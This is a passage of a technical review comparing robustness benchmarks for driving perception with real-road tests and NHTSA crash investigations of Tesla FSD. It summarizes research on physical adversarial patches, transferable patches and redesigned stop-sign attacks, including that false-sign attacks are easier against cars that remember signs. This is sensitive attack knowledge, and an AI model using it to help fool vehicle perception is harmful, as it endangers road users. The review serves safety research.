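The two papers best placed to make the equivalent comparison for adversarial attacks don't make it. Agnihotri and colleagues ran no attacks and list them as future work. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* attacks Cityscapes-trained networks and plots ACDC scores against scores on synthetic corruptions, but its analysis doesn't correlate the attack scores with the ACDC scores.

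Its known correlations can't fill the gap. The worst-corruption score correlates with ACDC at about 0.76 or slightly more. Suppose the attack score correlates with the worst-corruption score at 0.4, as in the earlier example. The correlation between attack score and ACDC must then lie within

0.4 × 0.76 ± √((1 − 0.4²)(1 − 0.76²))

which is anywhere from −0.29 to 0.90. Attack scores could be an excellent guide to real weather, or networks that resist attacks could tend to do worse in it.

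The missing figure could be calculated without new experiments if the benchmark's released evaluations include each network's ACDC scores, which the paper shows only as plots. The calculation would have to use the attacks with the small ℓ2 budget, since the usual ℓ∞ attacks reduce nearly every network's score to zero. It should also leave out Mask2Former, which faced a weaker set of attacks than the others, and correct for clean accuracy, which correlates strongly with the ℓ2 scores on ADE20K.

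Combining results from different papers is less promising. For example, Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues attacked 14 networks, none of which is among the five Cityscapes-trained networks that Sakaridis and colleagues scored on ACDC.

### Image classifiers give a less favourable answer

For image classification, researchers have compared scores on both kinds of test with accuracy on unmodified images. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions, including synthetic corruptions, PGD attacks and seven "natural" shifts, which are sets of unmodified photographs or video frames that differ from the original test images. The best known of these sets is ImageNetV2, which Recht and colleagues collected by repeating the procedure used to build the ImageNet test set.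 Every classifier is less accurate on ImageNetV2 than on the original test set.

Taori and colleagues wanted to separate robustness from general accuracy. They fitted a curve β that predicts accuracy on the new images from accuracy on the old ones, using classifiers with no special robustness training. A classifier's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats this prediction:

ρ(f) = accuracy on the new images − β(accuracy on the old images)

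For example, if classifiers with 80% accuracy on ImageNet usually score 69% on the new images and one of them scores 72%, its effective robustness is 3 points. This measure has a similar purpose to the partial correlation above.

Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to attacks. The attacks included budgets as small as half a grey level, so the lack of correlation with attacks can't be explained just by every classifier scoring zero. Clean accuracy predicted ImageNetV2 accuracy almost perfectly for the ordinary classifiers. Taori and colleagues conclude that robustness to synthetic changes at best only weakly predicts robustness to natural ones.

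Adversarial training did have some benefit on video. Two of the natural shifts test whether a classifier stays correct across neighbouring frames that look almost identical to a person, which is closer to what a car's camera records. Adversarially trained classifiers scored above the prediction by an average of 6.7 points on one set and 4.9 on the other. But ordinary classifiers still tended to do better, because adversarial training had reduced general accuracy so much. In ResNet-50 networks, it lowered accuracy on the difficult frames by 8.5 points on the first set and 0.7 on the second.

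At about the same time, Djolonga and colleagues studied 40 classifiers and, according to Taori and colleagues, reached similar conclusions. Hendrycks and colleagues were more optimistic. They found that training classifiers on synthetically altered images helped with ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Taori and colleagues confirmed the benefit, with an effective robustness of 11.2 points for one such classifier. One adversarially trained classifier reached an effective robustness of 22.7 points on the same images and also gained 5.7 points in actual accuracy. Synthetic robustness can therefore carry over to some natural shifts, though renditions of objects are very different from images of wet roads.

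These results conflict less with Agnihotri and colleagues' 0.759 than they seem to. The 0.24 is corrected for clean accuracy, unlike the 0.759. ACDC also contains real snow, whereas ImageNetV2 contains no deliberate change in weather, so there is little reason for simulated snow to predict accuracy on ImageNetV2. Taori and colleagues acknowledge that a particular corruption may predict a particular natural shift even if the average over many corruptions doesn't. In their data, brightness changes and Gaussian blur were among the better predictors for new photographs, but training on either brought no substantial effective robustness on those photographs. A corruption that ranks networks well, as synthetic snow does for ACDC, may likewise be a poor choice for training them.

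## Tests on real roads and vehicles

A labelled photograph of a foggy street can show which pixels a network gets wrong, but not what a car would do next. In closed-loop driving, small errors can cancel out or build up across frames. Few researchers have tested this on real vehicles, and their evidence comes mostly from steering networks, lidar and object detectors rather than semantic segmentation.

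### Altering the sensor data of a moving car

In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) tested 72 kinds of camera and lidar perturbation, none generated by an optimiser, in three settings. They first altered recorded sensor data and measured how the output changed. They then replayed recordings on a car's own computers to see whether each alteration ran fast enough. Finally, they altered the live sensor data while a Volkswagen Passat drove itself along a public street.

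The paper's results section mentions 42 camera perturbations, but its list and table contain 41. The 298 tests on recordings confirm the lower figure, because 41 camera perturbations at five severities plus 31 lidar perturbations at three make 298. The total of more than 740 tests includes another 298 on the car's hardware, so only 149 were drives. In 119 of these the team altered the sensor data, and the other 30 tested a retrained network in real weather. The results table lists roughly one outcome per drive with altered data, so the team seems to have driven each setting only once.

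The camera system was a version of DAVE-2, the steering network from the 2025 simulator tests described earlier. It was trained on 150 drives along the same street. The lidar system, Autoware Mini, finds obstacles without a neural network. It removes the ground points, groups the rest into clusters and draws a box around each cluster. A separate planner then steers around the boxes. The street has three curves and parked cars that jut into the lane, but no lane markings, junctions or pedestrian crossings. The car drove at 20 km/h.

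An alteration could run on the moving car only if it took less than 33 milliseconds per camera image. Simulated fog took 288 milliseconds and simulated falling rain took 40, so the camera results on the road cover snow, glare, darkness and raindrops, but not fog or falling rain.

### Errors on recordings and failures on the street

For the camera system, the error on recordings is the mean squared difference between the steering angles that DAVE-2 computes from the altered and the original images. In the paper, an angle of 3.14 is half a turn of the steering wheel, so the unit must be the radian. An error of 0.10 therefore means a typical deviation of √0.10 = 0.32 radians, or 18 degrees of the steering wheel.

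On the street, the team started at severity 5 and lowered the severity until the car completed the route. The table shows selected results, with the error averaged over the five severities.

| Camera perturbation | Error on recordings | Severities at which the drive failed |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflakes | 2.66 | 2 to 5 |
| Sun glare | 1.27 | 3 to 5 |
| Raindrops | 0.80 | None |
| Darkening | 0.56 | 5 |
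| JPEG compression | 0.35 | 3 to 5 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 0.23 | 3 to 5 |
| Snow | 0.21 | None |
| High-pass filter | 0.10 | 5 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.10 | None |

With the high-pass filter, which keeps mainly edges and fine detail, the car hit an obstacle after 96% of the route. It completed the route with full-strength raindrops, even though their error was eight times as large. The collision result is fragile, since the car would have finished a route 5% shorter. The filter's error was nearly the same at every severity, yet the car finished at severity 4. The car made only one drive per setting, so the collision could be partly bad luck.

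Across all settings, the rank correlation between error on recordings and failure on the road was 0.56. Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that recordings give only limited guidance. They also report no overlap between the five worst settings on recordings and the five worst on the road, but that comparison is weak if each setting had only one drive, because every failed drive then ties for worst. Their table shows that the most harmful perturbations could be identified from recordings. Among the perturbations that ran on the car, the five with the highest average error on recordings all failed on the road at every severity from 3 upwards. Others, such as JPEG compression and frosted-glass blur, could not be identified this way because they failed at three severities despite modest errors.

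The 0.56 also measures something different from the correlation of 0.759 between synthetic corruptions and ACDC scores, because it compares perturbations for one network rather than comparing networks. Someone testing on recordings could therefore misjudge which perturbation is most dangerous and still choose the right network.

Gaussian noise was one of the most harmful corruptions for the segmentation networks that Kamann and Rother tested, but it did not stop this car at any strength. One possible reason is that noise is different in every frame, so the steering errors it causes may largely cancel. Squared error does not reflect this because it ignores direction. If the steering wheel is always 18 degrees too far to the left, a car with a steering ratio of 15 to 1 and a wheelbase of 2.8 metres, both typical of a car this size, drifts 3.4 metres sideways over 30 metres of road unless something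 corrects it. If the error changes sign with every frame, the squared error is the same, but the car hardly leaves its line.

The drives partly fit this explanation. Histogram equalisation, which spreads out the brightness values in an image, produced the shakiest steering of any completed drive, but the car finished the route even with the equalisation at full strength. Sun glare made the car turn too little in the bends, and the car left its path about halfway through.

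### Lidar detections that flicker

For lidar, the main measure on recordings was retention, the share of the original boxes that the system still found after the alteration. Its correlation with failure on the road was only 0.40. Of the 20 lidar perturbations run on the moving car, 16 made it fail at one or more strengths, compared with 15 of 36 camera perturbations.

| Lidar perturbation | Average retention (%) | Lowest retention (%) | Strengths at which the drive failed |
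|---|---|---|---|
| Random thinning of points | 74 | 65 | None |
| Fewer laser beams | 75 | 65 | 2 and 3 |
| Simplified fog | 77 | 52 | 1 to 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94 | 90 | 3 |
| Uniform noise on objects only | 97 | 95 | 1 to 3 |

Uniform noise ended one drive after 10% of the route, although the system still found at least 90% of the boxes on the recording. (The paper's text gives the noise strength as 1, but its table shows a failure only at the strongest setting.) Random thinning removed far more boxes and caused no failure. Losing laser beams removed almost the same share of boxes as thinning, but it did cause a failure on the road.

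Lambertenghi and colleagues noticed that detections of parked cars briefly vanished and reappeared between frames. They suggest that this kept the planner from settling on a stable path. A car missing from 5% of frames at the wrong moments can therefore matter more than a distant one missing from all of them, but retention measures only how many boxes are missing.

The collisions in simulated lidar fog may show only that the approximation is harsh. Physical simulations of snow took 22 to 36 seconds per scan, and those of fog also exceeded the 200-millisecond limit, so the team wrote faster approximations. These delete distant points more often than near ones, following the same exponential law as the optical fog model described earlier, and add false points close to the sensor. On recordings, the fast fog and rain did more damage than the physical versions, and the team did not compare them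 with real fog or rain.

### Does training on altered images help in real weather?

The team then made one altered copy of every training image, choosing the perturbation and severity at random, and retrained DAVE-2 on the originals and copies. They drove the original and retrained networks along the street three times in each of five real conditions, without altering the images in software.

| Real condition | Original network: completed drives | Retrained network: completed drives |
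|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In the four difficult conditions, the retrained network completed all 12 drives and the original completed only one. This is the best evidence so far that unrealistic corruptions can be useful in training, because the test used a real car in real weather. The retrained network also kept closer to the intended line in normal conditions. However, the study didn't test a network trained on a few drives in real rain and glare, which might have done as well. It also can't show which perturbations helped.

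Synthetic tests can miss failures that occur in real weather. The original network completed its route with simulated raindrops at full strength, but failed in all three drives with real raindrops, after 35% to 61% of the route. The comparison is rough because the real-weather route was somewhat longer and nobody matched the size or number of the drops. Simulated glare, however, correctly predicted that the network would have trouble with real glare.

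All of these results come from one car on one street, driven slowly enough to stop within a few metres. The network had also been trained on that street in autumn, before the winter tests. Above all, DAVE-2 outputs a steering angle, not a segmentation mask, so the drives show how errors accumulate in a simple steering network but not how a planner would react if a segmentation network labelled a pedestrian as pavement.

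### Printed patches against segmentation

In a physical attack, the attacker has to get the perturbation into the camera's view, usually with an adversarial patch, which is a printed pattern optimised to disrupt a network. The attacker can change the pixels within the patch by any amount, but the patch covers only a small part of the scene.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2022), Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues tested adversarial patches on Cityscapes photographs, in the CARLA simulator and on a real street. They pasted the patches directly onto the photographs. For the simulator, they retrained the networks on CARLA images, computed new patches and placed them on roadside billboards 7.5 metres wide.

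The next table compares a "fixed" patch, optimised for one position in the image, with a "robust" patch, optimised for many random positions, sizes and levels of noise. It shows how many points of mIoU each patch removed relative to a random pattern of the same size. The patches on photographs cover about 2% of the image, and the simulator figures are averages over three billboards.

| Network | Photographs, fixed | Photographs, robust | Simulator, fixed | Simulator, robust |
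|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 16 | 12 | 0 | 3 |
| BiSeNet | 24 | 18 | 1 | 4 |
| DDRNet | 18 | 8 | 0 | 7 |

The fixed patch does the most damage on photographs but almost none in the simulator. Ranking attacks by their effect on photographs would therefore put first the attack that fails when the camera moves. The robust patch keeps some of its effect in the simulator, but the amount varies by network. DDRNet loses almost as much performance there as on photographs, while BiSeNet loses less than a quarter as much. Some of this variation may come from the new setting, since the networks, patches and apparent sizes all changed.

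The team also computed patches for each billboard's exact position. These lowered BiSeNet's score by 13 points at one location but by only 2 at each of the others. Averaging over scenes can hide a location where an attack works well.

For their test on a real street, Nesti and colleagues printed a one-by-two-metre poster designed to attack ICNet, with about a fourteenth of the area of the simulated billboard. The poster changed the predicted labels in a sizeable area around it, while a random poster did not. Parts of the image far from the poster stayed correct, and the effect weakened with distance. The team could not calculate mIoU because they had no human labels for these images (supplementary material, 2022). The result therefore only illustrates the real-world effect, and cannot be used to determine how many of the 12 points lost on photographs would also be lost with a printed poster.

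Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2022), in *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models*, extended the work to several patches at once. Two patches did more damage than one, but the effect again often stayed near the patches. A confined effect can still be harmful. In the simulator, parts of the pavement disappeared from ICNet's mask when the billboard was near the camera.

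### Patches for a network the attacker does not know

An attacker who wants to fool passing cars is unlikely to know which network each one uses. Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, computed a patch for each of seven networks and tested each patch on all seven, using Cityscapes photographs. A patch could sharply lower the accuracy of the network it was computed for, with SegFormer falling from 81.2% to 44.9% mIoU and BiSeNetV2 from 68.4% to 29.9%. On the other six networks, no patch lowered mIoU by even a quarter of a point more than a random pattern did.

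The damage spread further in SegFormer than in the convolutional networks, which fits what Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues found when they attacked small squares. But BiSeNetV2's larger loss shows that convolutional networks can be just as vulnerable.

A more recent patch does transfer to other networks. In *OmniPatch*, Aggarwal, Tomar and colleagues (2026) computed one patch against a transformer and a convolutional network together, then tested it on four other networks. It lowered their scores by 6 to 15 points more than a random pattern did. The two most affected networks belong to the same family as one of the two used to compute the patch, so the extra drops of 6 and 8 points in the others are a better guide to its effect on an unknown network. This test also used only photographs, and Aggarwal and colleagues say physical experiments are still necessary.

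Object detectors seem easier to fool with printed patterns than segmentation networks. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a camera in an approaching car filmed a pedestrian wearing a sheet of A4 paper. The detector found the person with more than 90% confidence when the paper was blank and missed them when it carried an adversarial patch. This was a simple demonstration, and the detector did not control the car. But it shows that the weak results of attacks on segmentation don't extend to every network in a vehicle.

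### From a fooled detector to a missed stop sign

A car does not necessarily drive into an object that its detector misses in single images. Stop signs were the most common target in research on attacks against automated driving, but the survey *SoK* (2022) found that no existing stop-sign study had tested the effect on a complete driving system.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) combined real images with simulated driving in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*. They printed stop signs with published attack patterns, filmed them from the roadway at distances of 4 to 45 metres, and measured how often each detector found the sign. They then simulated a complete driving system approaching a stop line at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour, with detections missed at the rates they had measured. The attacks had an average success rate of about 45% on the detectors,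 but caused no stop-sign violations in any setting where the car stopped for an ordinary sign.

The main reason is tracking. A tracker creates a record of an object once the detector has found it in several frames, and deletes the record only after several misses in a row. Under one attack, the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 metres, just before a car at 30 miles per hour has to brake. Baidu's Apollo driving software is set to delete a record after six misses in a row. If misses are independent, the chance of that is 0.096⁶, less than one in a million.

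The simulator decides each frame separately, so misses are independent of one another. On a real road, an attack that works at one angle and distance will probably work in the next few frames too. Long runs of misses would then be more common than in the simulator, and the result of zero violations may understate the risk.

The 45% is also misleading because it includes distances at which the detectors miss ordinary signs. The attack's success rate against the detector YOLO v2 averages 71% over the nine distance ranges. An unaltered sign would score 66% by the same calculation, since YOLO v2 never finds a sign more than 20 metres away. The attack therefore did not cause much of the apparent gap between fooling the detector and changing the driving.

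The violation rate also depends on how the car brakes and how its tracker is set. With gentle braking, one of the published attacks caused violations in 20% or 50% of runs at 35 miles per hour, depending on the tracker's settings. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks around the distances at which the car must decide, violations rose by about 70 percentage points on average. The redesigned attack on YOLO v5 caused violations in 80% of runs at 30 miles per hour and in all runs at 35.

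For pedestrians, collisions followed the published attack in 47% of simulated runs and the redesigned attack in 82%. The team added the attack patterns to real videos with software instead of printing them. They don't report any runs without a pattern, so some of the collisions might have happened anyway.

### Production cars that remember signs

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether printed versions of three published attacks could hide stop signs and speed-limit signs from four production cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. All three attacks had previously worked on networks their designers had no access to. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, 28 failed in all three attempts. The other two, both with stop signs and the same car, succeeded every time. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared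 with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

The team found that three of the four cars remember a sign's location. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Those three cars still reacted as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment of the approach, whereas a false sign needs to fool the car only once. If the approach has m stages and the attack succeeds in stage j with probability sⱼ, then

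P(real sign stays hidden) = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₘ

P(false sign appears) = 1 − (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₘ)

If an attack has a 50% chance of success in each of five stages, the real sign stays hidden through all five 3% of the time, and the false one appears in at least one 97% of the time. Averaging over single images gives 50% for both. When Wang and colleagues applied this reasoning to measured rates for the three hiding attacks, success fell from 57%, 87% and 48% to 7%, 45% and 5%. These figures are for attackers with full access to the network.

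Sign memory can't fully explain why the attacks failed on the production cars. The one car that did not keep signs in memory resisted all six versions of the attacks, while the car that two attacks fooled did keep them in memory. The patterns may not have worked on most of the cars' networks, just as segmentation patches rarely work on a network they were not made for.

The low test speed also helped the cars detect the sign. The team drove at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park, so they took 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres. At 30 miles per hour, a car covers that distance in less than four seconds and has fewer chances to detect the sign. The team tested only hiding attacks on the cars. Attacks with false signs, which memory makes easier, might have succeeded much more often than 6.7% of the time.

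Signs are also unusually easy for a car to remember because they don't move. A car can't rely on a minute-old detection of a pedestrian, so the low success rate of attacks on sign recognition may not apply to pedestrian detection.

### What is lost between image and road

Adversarial perturbations are usually weaker on real roads than in digital tests. The optimiser tunes them to particular pixel values in a particular network, so a new viewing angle, a different network or a tracker can each weaken them. Pasting a patch onto photographs therefore usually overstates the danger of the same patch on a billboard. False signs are an exception, because a car can store a sign it detected only briefly, which makes the error last.

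Corruptions aren't tuned the way adversarial perturbations are, and their effects can become larger or smaller on the road, as with the high-pass filter and the simulated raindrops. This makes it harder to tell which corruptions are dangerous, so an engineer can't correct for the gap between test and road results by subtracting a fixed amount from every result.

For both kinds of disturbance, the effect of errors depends heavily on how they are spread over time. Suppose a segmentation network misses a pedestrian in half of all frames. If the cause is sensor noise that changes with every frame, and the misses are independent, the chance of six misses in a row is 1.6%, so a tracker would usually keep a pedestrian it had already detected. Fog hardly changes in the third of a second that six frames take. The same 50% miss rate could then mean that the network misses the pedestrian in every frame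 beyond 40 metres and in none closer, so the tracker would have no detections to work from until the car was within 40 metres.

The printed stop signs behaved more like fog than like noise, because their effect depended on distance. With one of the published patterns, YOLO v5 missed the sign in 96% of frames at 30 to 35 metres and in none at 5 to 15 metres. Most single-image benchmarks would report only the average across distances.

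## What crash investigations show

Crash investigators work back from a failure to its cause, whereas a robustness test starts with an altered image. The most relevant case is a US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-only driver-assistance system that requires driver supervision.

### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

On 17 October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system. The opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes in which a Tesla with FSD switched on had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the last stage before it closes a case or seeks a recall. By then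 it had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal, and the estimated number of vehicles covered had risen from 2.4 million to 3,203,754.

The alleged defect had also changed. In 2024, it was a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. In NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the second stage, it is a failure to detect that poor visibility has degraded the system and to warn the driver. Tesla developed a separate FSD function for this, called degradation detection, when it began to abandon radar in mid-2021. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this function failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed more crashes of this kind, though NHTSA doesn't say how many. In each of them, FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never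 detected it.

The documents don't describe the networks inside FSD, so the crashes are evidence about camera-based driving in general rather than about semantic segmentation. The crashes still allow a rough check on researchers' choice of test conditions. ACDC and the common-corruptions suite both include fog, but neither has a category for sun glare or dust. The suite's brightness corruption lightens the whole image evenly, unlike a low sun in one part of the view.

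The nine crashes are also a poor guide to which conditions are most dangerous, because NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility covers only conditions that the car cannot clear. A footnote in NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) gives general rain and darkness as examples of conditions that wipers and headlights may clear. A crash caused by ordinary darkness would therefore probably not count, even though night is the hardest condition on ACDC.

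### Tesla's update

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to degradation detection the next day. Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This does not mean that the update would have prevented those three, and it implies that the update would have made no difference in the other six.

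Even three may be too favourable as a guide to future crashes. NHTSA says Tesla made updates in response to known crashes in the case. Updates made after studying particular crashes are likely to work better on those than on new ones. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. It was also concerned that the updated system could still fail to detect poor visibility or warn the driver.

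Tesla also said in an April 2025 earnings call that a "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation caused by glare. NHTSA has asked for the tests behind this claim. A fix for glare would not necessarily help in fog or dust, which scatter light before it reaches the camera.

### What NHTSA asked for in July 2026

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, contains 24 requests. Several concern quantities that segmentation benchmarks do not measure. NHTSA asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscuring condition after it comes into view, and how much longer it takes to alert the driver. It also asks for the greatest distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, along with the visibility range or fog density where Tesla knows it. Finally, it requests the numbers of correct detections,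 misses and false alarms for two versions of the software that detects poor visibility.

NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. It requests material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us" as well. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) suggests that the document almost certainly shows radar detecting situations that cameras miss, but this is a guess based on the document's title.

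The original deadline was 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended it to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those for details of each crash and for the radar material. NHTSA had apparently neither closed the case nor announced a recall by early December. Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD in November, and the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) list improved speed handling in bad weather. That could reduce the harm from poor visibility, but only if the system recognises the bad weather.

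### Detecting poor visibility is a separate task

An mIoU score on foggy images doesn't measure whether a system that labels pixels badly detects the problem and slows down or continues at full speed. Even an accurate network can be poor at flagging its own mistakes, as was DDP, the most accurate of Cai and colleagues' networks on ACDC.

Pixel uncertainty may not be enough either, because when fog hides a car, a network can confidently label the smooth grey area as road or sky. Estimating the image's condition directly is another option, but it worked poorly in Aher's test on the DRIVE-C videos.

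A warning also has to come early enough. A car travelling at speed v, whose driver takes τ seconds to respond and then brakes at a constant deceleration a, needs a distance of

d = vτ + v²/(2a)

to stop. At 90 km/h (25 metres per second), with τ = 2 seconds and a = 6 metres per second squared, this is 50 + 52 = 102 metres. Suppose that fog hides a stationary car until it is 60 metres away. If the alert comes only when the car appears, the driver uses up 50 metres before braking and hits it at about 80 km/h. The alert therefore has to respond to the fog, before there is any obstacle to detect. Alternatively, the system could slow to about 63 km/h, from which the driver could stop within 60 metres.

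Frequent false alarms could make such an alert useless, because drivers might learn to ignore it. Suppose that visibility is poor in 50 of 10,000 minutes of driving, and that a detector recognises 95% of those minutes but also gives a false alarm in 2% of the clear ones. It would produce about 48 correct alerts and 199 false ones, so about four in five would be false. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more fog. NHTSA asks Tesla about this trade-off, requesting details of every change the company has made since April 2023 to reduce false braking related to poor visibility.

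A suitable test would use video that starts in clear conditions and runs into fog or glare. It would record when the system flags the condition, when it first misses a vehicle or pedestrian, and how many false alarms it raises on clear drives. ACDC is unsuitable because its labelled images are single frames taken when the weather was already intense. Software could add gradually thickening fog to a clear video, though the result would depend on how realistic the fog was.

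### Would an attack appear in the record?

NHTSA's documents on the reduced-visibility crashes do not mention adversarial perturbations. This is weak evidence about how often attacks happen, because NHTSA selected these cases for reduced visibility. The July 2026 letter defines reduced visibility by conditions such as airborne obscurants and light sources, so a crash caused by an altered sign in clear weather would not qualify.

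Investigators might not recognise an attack. If a perturbation made a car miss a pedestrian, the log would show an undetected pedestrian, as it would after an ordinary error. The car would be unlikely to issue a degradation alert, because the image would look clear. Video might not reveal the perturbation, because compression can remove changes of a few grey levels. Someone could also take down a printed pattern before investigators arrive. To test for an attack, investigators would need the original camera images and the version of the network running at the time.

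If attacks caused n crashes, and investigators recognised each one independently with probability q, the chance that none would appear in the record is

P(no recorded attack) = (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 1% and n = 50, the chance of an empty record is 61%, even after 50 such crashes. These numbers are invented, and they give no reason to think that attacks are common. The poor results of printed attacks against production cars are better evidence than an empty record that attacks are rare, at least for attempts to hide traffic signs.

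Keyword searches would have the same difficulty. In a separate NHTSA case about traffic violations, Tesla had to review 8,313 records and, according to Asianet Newsable, complained that searching for related keywords returned many irrelevant items. A search for "fog" or "red light" can at least find crashes that someone described in those words, but no keyword would identify an attack that nobody noticed, because the record wouldn't mention it.

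### Red lights and stopped vehicles

That separate case began on 7 October 2025 and covers about 2.88 million Teslas. Electrek (2026) reports that NHTSA had linked 58 incidents to cars using FSD, including crashes in which they ran red lights and crossed into opposing lanes, and that documented violations reached 80 by December. NHTSA says in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) that it will assess whether FSD accurately detects traffic signals, signs and lane markings and responds to them appropriately. The incidents may therefore include both perception errors and bad decisions after correct perception.

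Testing on foggy or adversarially perturbed images would not reveal a bad decision of this kind, and even a perfect segmentation mask would not prevent it. Cityscapes puts red and green traffic lights in the same class, so a network can score 100% without providing the information a car needs to stop at a red light.

Speed limits are a similar problem. In October 2026, NHTSA began considering a petition about Tesla robotaxis allegedly speeding in active school zones. It has not yet opened a formal investigation, and UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* reports that the material mentions no crashes. If the allegation is correct, the cars may have detected the road and the children correctly but applied the wrong speed limit.

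Investigators also group crashes by what the car hit. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports an investigation of openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software, after five crashes into stopped vehicles. This grouping doesn't show whether visibility contributed to the crashes. A test set for this failure would need many stopped vehicles in ordinary conditions and a measure of whether the car brakes.

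The driver can also be part of the failure. In October 2026, a Tesla in California drove through a motorway closure marked with cones and flares and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that the driver said he was asleep with FSD on, though investigators had not confirmed that it was active. If his account is right, the system failed to respond to both the closure and a sleeping driver, and a test of the road-facing camera covers only its response to the closure.

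### Late reports and missing details

NHTSA learns of many crashes through a standing order that requires manufacturers to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. In August 2025 it opened an audit of Tesla's compliance. NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) lists more than 120 reports, many of which arrived several months or more after the crash, though most were due within one or five days of Tesla learning of it. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. The list includes one of the four crashes that prompted the visibility case.

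Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD on, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA has also narrowed its definition of a relevant crash, which in 2024 was one in which FSD had been on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. In 2026 it reduced this to 15 seconds, so a crash 20 seconds after the driver took over would no longer count.

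After a fatal crash in New Jersey in August 2026, Tesla confirmed that Autopilot (its older driver-assistance system) or FSD had been on at some point in the 30 seconds before impact. The driver might have taken over before the car left the road. Tesla withheld the crash description and software version as confidential, according to UA.News' *Tesla confirms driver-assistance system was active 30 seconds before fatal crash*. Hill and Parkinson (2026) also question how much the public can learn from such redacted records in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. Without a description, nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can tell whether a crash resembles anything in a robustness benchmark.

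### Why crash counts give no failure rate

A complete list of crashes would still not show how dangerous a condition is. That requires the number of miles driven in it:

Crash rate in condition c = crashes in c / miles driven in c

If 10 of 1,000 crashes happened in poor visibility, whether poor visibility is dangerous depends on how much driving took place in it.

| Share of miles in poor visibility (%) | Crash rate compared with clear conditions |
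|---|---|
| 0.1 | About 10 times as high |
| 1 | The same |
| 5 | About a fifth |

Crash counts can also rise because more people use a system. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counts 236 crashes with Tesla driver assistance in July 2026, the highest monthly figure so far. But FSD's paying customers rose 67%, from 1.04 million to 1.74 million, between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they’ve waited for* (2026). Crashes could therefore rise considerably without any increase in the rate per customer. The comparison is approximate because the crash count includes Autopilot and customers may drive more or less than before.

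In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for miles driven by month, vehicle model and driving mode, including manual driving. These figures would allow a comparison of crash rates with FSD on and off, but not specifically in fog, because NHTSA doesn't ask for miles by visibility. Tesla would have to estimate those, for example by matching each car's time and location with weather records. Its own detector could not supply them reliably, since it would leave out the foggy miles it failed to recognise. Drivers also choose when to use FSD, and many may turn it off in the thickest fog, so a crash rate based on the remaining miles could understate how badly the system would perform there.
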